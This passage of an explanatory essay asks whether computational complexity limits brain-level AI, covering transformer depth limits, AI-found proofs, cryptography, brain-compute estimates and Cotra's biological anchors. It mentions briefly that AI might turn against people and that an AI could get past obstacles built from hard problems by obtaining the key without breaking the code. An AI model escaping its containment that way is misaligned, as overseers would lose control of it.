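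The reply therefore holds wherever a good answer is nearly as valuable as the best one, but not where an answer is either right or useless, as with a password or a mathematical proof.

### Specialising and changing the problem

A general method often does more work than a particular job needs. Sorting a million numbers by comparing them in pairs takes about 20 million comparisons. If the numbers are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can instead count how many candidates got each mark, which takes one pass through the list.

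The savings can be much greater for harder problems. Naam cited protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially difficult. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, by learning from known structures instead of simulating the physics. It is specialised to proteins that occur in nature.

This reply is strong for any single task. But for a machine with the full range of human abilities, someone or something has to find all the useful regularities, which brings back the problem of learning.

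Gwern also suggests changing the problem. A warehouse robot may see less well than a person, but the owner can paint lines or put barcodes on the floor. This can replace a lot of human labour, but it doesn't give the robot a person's ability to find its way around an unfamiliar building.

### What a million times more computation buys

Gwern also points to faster code and more hardware. Suppose n is the size of the largest problem a machine can handle, and its owner then gets a million times more computation.

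- If the cost is n², the machine can handle a problem 1,000 times as large, because 1,000² is a million.
- If the cost is 2ⁿ, it can handle n + 20, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

A planner who could compare every combination of 50 yes-or-no choices could then compare every combination of 70.

Gwern argues that an agent with better chips and more careful programs can solve problems two or ten times larger, so the best agent's lead needn't be slight. That is true if the cost is polynomial. If the cost is 2ⁿ, even a million-fold advantage adds only about 20 to n, so it can't double the size of any problem larger than 20. The critics are right that hardware hardly helps when exhaustive search is the only method.

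But 20 extra steps can make a large difference. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that checks every line needs about a million times more computation to look four moves further ahead, counting each player's moves separately. With the same increase, programs that skip lines they can prove irrelevant can look up to about eight moves further. Against an otherwise equal opponent, even four extra moves are usually enough to win.

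Small advantages also add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If we ignore draws and treat that as its chance of winning, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

Gwern sees the same pattern in nature. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Each extra neuron may well have added less than the one before, but people still built cities and went to the Moon, so the extra neurons clearly mattered. Neuron counts are only a rough guide to intelligence, since elephants have about three times as many as people.

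Whether small advantages bring large rewards depends on the task. In races, markets and games, the winner takes most of the prize, so a small advantage can bring a large reward. But if a delivery company's route is already within 0.05% of the shortest, a perfect route would save hardly any fuel. Gwern's reply shows that premise 4 is not a general law, but it doesn't show that small advantages always bring large rewards.

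### Optiland

Fortnow calls the present situation "Optiland", a world in which people get most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptography stays secure. He argued in a 2022 article that AI and better optimisation programs were leading there. But machine learning still failed at simple arithmetic, such as adding up a long list of numbers, and his dream of having an AI fill in and check the proofs in one of his papers seemed a long way off.

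In November 2026 he wrote on Computational Complexity that he had failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves in less than five years. As recently as that June, he had complained there that he couldn't get an AI to give him a fully checked proof of the trivial fact that P stays the same if you swap "yes" and "no" answers. By the end of October, OpenAI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, with a proof that a computer could check.

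Complexity theorists used to joke that whoever proved P = NP would win seven million dollars instead of one, by using the result to solve the other six Millennium Prize problems. AI has since helped to settle two of those six, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and on the Riemann hypothesis, without relying on P = NP. Fortnow now says we are running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP, and asks what it would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't do by other means.

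In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on 3 December, he reconciles this with his belief that P ≠ NP by arguing that it might be true while satisfiability programs and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". He would still like P to equal NP, with a fast method, because that would speed up progress on problems such as curing diseases without the worry that AI models might turn against people. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch doubts in the comments that civilisation would survive the period when all the codes were broken.

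Optiland describes how things have gone so far, and no theorem supports it. OpenAI's October manuscripts allow a rough check on how complete it is, because a practical method for solving NP-complete problems would find every reasonably short proof. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model solved or made progress on 372 of them, a little over 9%.

That is far short of what P = NP would bring, but far beyond blind search. Most of the results took an average of about three hours of the kind of computation that ChatGPT Pro uses for thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In three hours, a supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second could at best try every string of 73 binary digits, which is about nine letters of text and too short for any interesting proof. The model must have found its proofs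 by trying only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results also came from a single prompt to a single agent. So the 9% may reflect how little effort went into each problem as well as how hard the problems were. The failures are also difficult to interpret because some of the remaining statements may be false or have only very long proofs, in which case even P = NP wouldn't have helped.

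Fortnow's list of successes on the blog Computational Complexity included a faster way to multiply n × n matrices, in about n^2.25 steps. The model solved hundreds of problems that specialists had left open, despite an exponential search space and without a general method for search.

### A limit on transformers

One complexity result does apply directly to the systems that companies sell. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed number of layers, often around a hundred. In each layer, the network combines information from each word (or piece of a word) with information from the words before it, then does a small calculation on the result. A longer text gives the network more words to process at once, but no more layers.

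In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal compared transformers with threshold circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. A few layers of these gates can add up a list of numbers, multiply two numbers or sort a list, and longer inputs don't need more layers. The computation in a transformer layer consists of steps like these, provided the network stores its numbers to a modest precision. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can therefore compute only what threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute.

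Such circuits seem to be bad at tasks in which each step depends on the last. In the shell game, for example, someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups many times. The task is to work out where the ball is from the list of swaps. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. A reader of Computational Complexity complained in June that after almost 40 years nobody could show that these shallow circuits fail even on NP-complete problems.

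The limit is also less severe in practice than it sounds. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps need only ten rounds. If each round took two layers, 100 layers would be enough for 2⁵⁰ swaps, more than anyone will ever type. The limit is a bigger obstacle for tasks with no such shortcut, such as working out what an arbitrary computer program will do after a given number of steps. Shallow threshold circuits can add, so the failures at addition that Fortnow mentioned in 2022 must have come from the training rather than from this limit.

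Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. The model adds each word it produces to its input and runs through all its layers again, so a long answer gives it many passes in sequence. In a second paper, from 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much computational power this adds to slightly modified transformers for an input of length n.

| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
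|---|---|
| None | At most what fixed-depth threshold circuits can |
| About log n | Only slightly more |
| A fixed multiple of n | At least everything a finite automaton can, including the shell game |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the same year, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed that a transformer writing T steps can imitate any circuit of T gates. They also trained small transformers on tasks like the shell game, and the networks learned these tasks much better when they could write out the steps.

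Merrill and Sabharwal later found another way around the limit. If the number of layers grows in proportion to log n, a transformer can play the shell game without writing anything, and can also tell whether two points in a network are connected. Adding meaningless filler words gives a transformer more room to compute but no extra passes, and it still can't solve anything that shallow threshold circuits can't.

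All these theorems are about what some setting of the network's weights could do, and training may fail to find that setting. Each written step also requires another pass through the network, but developers already accept this extra computation. Current models routinely write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the hours of thinking behind the October manuscripts were of this kind. An argument that fixed depth prevents language models from doing step-by-step computation applies only to a model that has to answer at once.

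### Problems built to be hard

The theorems still rule out guarantees. If P ≠ NP, no program can find the shortest round trip on every map, or the best plan in every situation, in polynomial time. For problems that aren't computable, Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, also distinguishes solving every case from solving a particular one. No AI can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but the theorem doesn't rule out an answer for any particular program.

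Guarantees matter in some work, such as proving that aircraft software can never fail. But people can't give guarantees for every possible input either, so brain-level AI doesn't need to.

Steep cost curves do stop machines in cryptography. Most hard problems in everyday life were not designed to be hard, and they have patterns that a clever program can use. The designer of a cipher tries to remove every such pattern and also chooses the size of the problem. If trying every key is the best attack, finding a 128-bit key takes up to about 10¹³ years at 10¹⁸ keys a second. An attacker with a million times more computation would still need up to about ten million years, and the designer can cancel that improvement by adding 20 bits to the key.

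That security depends on there being no better attack. Codes rely on typical cases being hard to solve, which is still unproved, and Zhang explains that the existence of uncomputable problems doesn't prove it. Pebblebed's essay nonetheless says that the strength of complexity theory is why serious people mostly don't worry about AI breaking codes. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI had helped to improve attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. Neither result endangered a system in use. In late November, amid rumours of larger discoveries, 21 cryptographers formed a group to assess such attacks and advise on how to disclose them.

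An attacker also doesn't have to solve the hard problem. Gwern lists some of the US National Security Agency's methods, revealed in documents leaked by Edward Snowden: intercepting computers in the post to add hidden hardware, stealing keys, tapping cables and planting weaknesses in software. The difficulty of factoring is often one of the least important parts of a system's security. Pebblebed's proposal to build obstacles around AI out of hard problems would have the same weakness, since an AI might find the key without breaking the code.

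## How many operations per second would match a brain?

No theorem gives the number of operations per second that brain-level AI needs, so an estimate has to start from measurements of brains and computers. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, and consulted more than 30 experts.

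Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. That number may be far higher than the minimum needed. He compares this to planning a brick bridge after seeing only one. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do. His figures also assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

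### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Whatever happens inside a cell matters to the rest of the brain only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out much of the cell's chemistry. The calculation is

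(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A low average spike rate is plausible because spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the energy supply limits neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings often show higher rates than Lennie's, perhaps because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Several earlier estimates assumed an average of about 100 spikes per second, a rate that some neurons can exceed.

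At the low end of the last factor, the computer handles a spike with one addition, adding the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The high end of 100 FLOP accounts for possible complications. For example, the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher allowed 40 FLOP for that.

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. A very simple rule, applied every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, take about 120 FLOP per 0.1 millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the totals are roughly 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as for the synapses.

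The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to recent spikes take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent roughly doubles or triples the compute needed to run an artificial network. Carlsmith therefore assumes that learning also fits within 100 FLOP per spike. He expects other signalling, such as chemicals that drift between cells or weak electric fields, to add little because most of it is slower or less precisely targeted than spikes.

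The result depends heavily on assuming that an idle synapse needs no computation. If a simulation had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Simulating some neurons may require even shorter time steps, because cells in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten millionths of a second.

The method can also overestimate badly. Suppose an engineer who didn't understand computers applied it to the V100, a 2017 graphics chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick, the engineer would conclude that matching the chip takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times fewer. The method may overestimate the brain in a similar way, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work.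 In some networks of several thousand neurons, about ten variables capture most of the activity.

### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and then scales up. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a popular choice because researchers can control the light that enters it and record the signals that leave. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and movement. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain. He allowed 100 calculations per detection and ten detections per fibre per second:

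10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second.

The brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, energy use or synapses. That gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. It adjusts to different light levels, anticipates where a moving object will be, and sends a signal when an expected flash doesn't come. Neural networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells use about 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his range from counting spikes is too low. The researchers hadn't shown that their networks needed to be so large, and he was unsure how much computation a whole retina would need.

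Another version uses image recognition. A network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to label a photograph, with roughly human accuracy on a standard test. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith guesses that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that fully matching human recognition would take 100 times more computation:

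10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Lower and higher guesses for the inputs give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up". Better measurements might not help, because the fraction of the visual cortex that an image classifier replaces may not be well defined. The visual cortex does many things besides labelling pictures, and in mice its activity also reflects how the animal is moving.

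### What 20 watts can pay for

The limit method uses the brain's energy supply. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without keeping a record of the old value. Two possible states have become one, so the cell has lost entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit therefore costs at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. The brain is at about 310 kelvins and uses about 20 watts, so

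- energy per bit: 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules
- bits erased per second: 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹.

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases roughly as many bits as one number contains. With 8-bit numbers, a perfectly efficient computer running on 20 watts could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Current multiplication circuits erase many more bits, so a computer using them would be limited to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

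This doesn't strictly limit the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, not for computing. For example, factoring a product of two primes loses no information, because multiplying the factors gives the original number back. In theory, a device could factor the number without erasing anything, although an ordinary computer may need an enormous number of FLOP to do so. If the brain did much of its work in this reversible way, a computer might need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match it.

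Carlsmith thinks that is unlikely, mainly because the brain seems to use far more energy than the physical minimum. A typical spike in the cortex releases enough energy to erase at least 10¹⁰ bits, and much of that energy goes into transmitting the signal. The physical limit alone is therefore less convincing than what biologists know about how inefficiently neurons use energy.

### Counting messages

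A computer can have plenty of arithmetic units and still be slow because data take too long to reach them. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, therefore compared brains and supercomputers by how much they communicate. Her group, AI Impacts, used a benchmark in which a computer builds a large network of points and searches through it. The score is the number of links it follows each second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS). Nobody can run the benchmark on a brain, but a spike that crosses a synapse is much like a step along a link:

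(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

Sequoia, the best supercomputer on this benchmark in 2015, scored 2.3 × 10¹³. The estimates for the brain range from slightly slower than Sequoia to almost 30 times faster. At the prices of the time, matching the brain's estimated communication would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

AI Impacts also found that eight top supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But engineers chose that ratio to suit the programs that supercomputers run, and evolution may have produced a different one. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith 2020) also describes a rougher comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who estimated that the brain communicates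 no more than a single V100 GPU does. That would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. These two versions of the same method differ by a factor of at least 100.

### Carlsmith's answer

| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Counting spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, from edge and motion detection | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from networks that predict spikes | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
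| Energy limit, with 8-bit FLOP | At most 10²¹, unless the brain computes reversibly |
| Communication, by TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | 10¹⁴ or less |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%. He stresses that these are personal judgements and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. The experts who agreed to talk to him may also have favoured low figures.

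The overlap between the rows is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because counting spikes and counting TEPS both start by multiplying the number of synapses by the spike rate. An error in either number would affect both estimates. The number of operations per second needed to match a brain is very uncertain, but none of the methods gives an astronomical figure like those for the lookup table.

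### How complicated is one neuron?

Much of the remaining uncertainty concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Simple models add up all the inputs at once, but real dendrites can produce local spikes, so the effect of an input depends on what else arrives on the same branch.

Letting each branch of a neuron respond to its own inputs need not add much computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and deciding how strongly to respond to the total takes ten. The whole calculation takes 1,010 FLOP. Now suppose the inputs are spread over ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and responds to its own total. The branches take 10 × 110 FLOP, and the cell body takes another 20 to combine their results, which makes 1,120. The neuron can now compute more complex functions of its inputs with only 11% more computation. The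 increase could be far larger if the branches need updating every millisecond while spikes arrive only rarely, in which case 100 branches could raise the computation about a hundredfold.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found evidence of much greater complexity in a study that they posted in 2020 and published in 2021. They started with a detailed computer model of a neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Carlsmith works out the cost from the number of multiplications, each followed by an addition:

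- first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million
- other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million.

The network therefore does about ten million multiplications and ten million additions per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling this to 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which stays open for a relatively long time and responds to voltage as well as chemicals. When the researchers removed its effects from their model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

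The experiment shows that a simple sum of inputs is a poor description of this model neuron. It is weaker evidence about how much computation a brain needs. Beniaguev and his colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough, and a brain might work just as well if its neurons' spikes were slightly less predictable. Something can also be hard to predict without being useful for computing. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do the supercomputer's work. Beniaguev's team proposed a good test, teaching a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. If that worked, the case for very high estimates would be much stronger.

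### Dettmers's 10²¹

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in *The Brain vs Deep Learning* that the brain performs at least 10²¹ FLOP/s. He compared each neuron to a small image-recognition network, with the dendrites doing much of the neuron's processing. He considered the figure a lower bound because it leaves out learning, proteins, gene regulation and non-neuronal cells. He concluded that machines were unlikely to overtake people this century.

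Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”*, writes out the multiplication behind the figure:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10²¹.

The formula uses 86 billion neurons and 200 steps a second. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses and 250 dendritic branches. The two fives are the five most recent moments at the synapse and the five most recent on the branch. The formula therefore requires a separate operation for every combination of a synapse, a branch and a recent moment at each.

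Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, objects that most of these combinations are pointless because a synapse usually isn't on the branch in question. A program could process each synapse once and then each branch once, which takes 10,250 operations instead of 2.5 million, or about 240 times fewer. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of comparing all pairs of past moments, which reduces the count by another factor of 25. Most synapses are idle at any moment, which reduces it by about another factor of ten. Altogether, Byrnes gets a figure about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He presents this as a reason to reject Dettmers's number, not as his own estimate for the brain.

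His criticism is persuasive, and Dettmers's own figures also imply a lower estimate. The formula implies 860 trillion synapses, but elsewhere in the essay Dettmers says the brain has about 10 trillion. He also writes that 50 billion of the 86 billion neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with about 15 inputs each.

Dettmers also argued that evolution must have made the brain extremely efficient because the brain uses so much of our food. That is plausible for a device made of living cells. But evolution had to work with slow, unreliable parts grown from a limited set of genes, and it could never start over, so its best solution may not be the best one for a chip. Ten years later, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers again based his case on "the physical reality of computation".

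### The case for far less

Machines can sometimes match people with much less computation than a brain uses. A chess program that beats every human player can use a network with fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, whereas a honeybee's brain has perhaps a billion synapses. But chess may be unusual, because human brains didn't evolve to play it.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very cautious upper bound even for a machine as good at science as John von Neumann. He starts with Carlsmith's method but prefers the low end of each range: 10¹⁴ synapses, a rate closer to 0.1 spikes per second than to 1, and one FLOP per spike. He expects a further large reduction, perhaps a hundredfold, because programmers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons.

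Software copies of an old game console illustrate that saving. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it exactly on a PC struggled to reach full speed even with a processor a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, less exact copies played the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs. Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100, and it assumes that someone has worked out which of the brain's details matter.

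He gave a 75% probability that a single gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough after a few years of software improvements. Its graphics card, the RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, even though they only required a machine on a par with people, a lower standard than matching von Neumann.

Memory is the weaker part of Byrnes's argument. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs one byte, a machine needs 100 terabytes, thousands of times more than a gaming PC has. Byrnes replied that an adult brain probably stores only about 10 gigabytes of knowledge, the amount someone would collect by permanently remembering 100 bits every second for 25 years. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000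 books almost by heart. The higher figure exceeds the 24 gigabytes on the graphics card, but Byrnes kept his probabilities roughly the same. He also accepts that his whole argument about memory could be wrong, and that a machine might then need 10 to 100 terabytes.

### Copying a brain in detail

All these estimates concern a machine that does what a brain does. Brain emulation is more demanding because the computer must reproduce the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run an emulation, which depends almost entirely on the level of detail.

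| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Chemical reactions of metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants expected the necessary level to lie between spikes and metabolism, whose estimates differ by a factor of ten million. The participants are unlikely to be representative. The figures are also rough. Carlsmith points out that the method used elsewhere in the table would seem to give 10¹⁹ for spikes.

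Recent simulations show how much the detail matters. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Their model divides each neuron into many compartments with separate voltages. On Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer capable of about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it took about 32 seconds to simulate one second. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons. If the simulation occupied the whole machine and the cost grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain in real time would need about

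4 × 10¹⁷ × 32 × 10,000 ≈ 10²³ FLOP/s.

A group led from Fudan University in Shanghai used much simpler neurons and reached human scale in 2024, with 86 billion neurons and almost 48 trillion synapses. Their simulation ran on 14,012 GPUs and was roughly 65 to 120 times slower than real time. The main bottleneck was moving data, not arithmetic. Eugene Izhikevich had a similar problem in an earlier simulation. Storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program recomputed the connections at every step.

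Neither large simulation thinks or remembers as a brain does. Dettmers criticized brain simulations in general on these grounds, saying researchers can check that the electrical activity looks realistic, but usually not that it does anything useful. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that more computing power wouldn't solve this by itself. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Running a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would take less than 10⁹ FLOP/s, which any laptop can supply. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations, partly because a map of the connections doesn't show how strongly each one acts.

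The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which reviews the field's progress since Sandberg and Bostrom, accordingly treats simulation as one of three tasks, alongside recording the activity of neurons and mapping their connections. Even complete data might not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and change everything in it, but the methods failed to reveal how the chip processes information.

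### The price in chips

In 2020 a V100 performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. Nvidia's B200, which is now common in AI data centres, performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's chief executive put the price of that generation of chips at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024. The table uses a price of $35,000 and covers only the chips, not buildings, networks or electricity.

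| FLOP/s | Where the figure comes from | B200 chips at full speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper bound | One, at 5% of capacity | $35,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" enough | One, at about half capacity | $35,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of the range from counting spikes | About 45 | $1.6 million |
| 10²¹ | Dettmers; Carlsmith's "less than 10%" threshold | About 450,000 | $16 billion |
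| 10²⁵ | Emulation that tracks metabolism | About 4.5 billion | $160 trillion |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip does enough arithmetic to match a brain. Even Dettmers's figure would require only a very large data centre, which is physically possible, although so many chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. Only detailed emulation is clearly too expensive.

Memory could cost more than arithmetic. A B200 holds up to 192 gigabytes, so storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take more than 500 chips, costing about $18 million. If Byrnes is right that a brain's knowledge fits in 100 gigabytes, one chip could hold it.

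## How much computation would it take to produce such a system?

One chip may do enough arithmetic to run a mind, but someone has to find the right program first, and that search can take far more computation than running the result. The language model GPT-3 runs on a medium-sized computer, but training it on the same computer would have taken tens or hundreds of years, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. Training compute is also harder to estimate from biology than the compute needed to run a mind. We can count a brain's synapses, but it isn't obvious what counts as its training, which could be one childhood or the whole of animal evolution.

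Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, considered several answers. A model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did (Epoch AI, *Grokking bioanchors*). This isn't quite the same as brain-level AI, but Cotra thought that such a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.

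### Six biological anchors

The weights in the table are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor gives roughly the right minimum.

| Anchor | Quantity taken from biology | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's operations from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's operations per second | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's operations per second and the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
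| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's operations per second | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's operations per second | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The operations of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts with a simple multiplication:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP.

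Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, mainly because machines need much more experience than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution. The result was 10²⁷ FLOP, which she then adjusted because no company had yet trained a transformative model. In 2019 DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP, costing around $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. If slightly more computation were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done it already, so she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

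The three neural-network anchors start with a model that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, ten times Cotra's central figure for the brain. She gave it about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because networks in 2020 had roughly that ratio of parameters to operations. The training compute is

F × H × K × Pᵅ.

F is the number of FLOP the model uses per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples the model needs. Data from existing networks suggested that K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

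Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At 2020 prices this would have cost about $200 million. (The medians in the table come from sampling a range of values for every factor, so they don't equal the product of the middle values.)

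The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word finds out immediately whether it was right, whereas it may take months to see whether someone has become better at learning new skills. Natural selection could judge an animal's brain only by how well the animal survived and reproduced. Cotra therefore treated a horizon of about a year as the default, but she considered shorter ones plausible:

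- **Short:** 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds
- **Medium:** 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of about 9 hours
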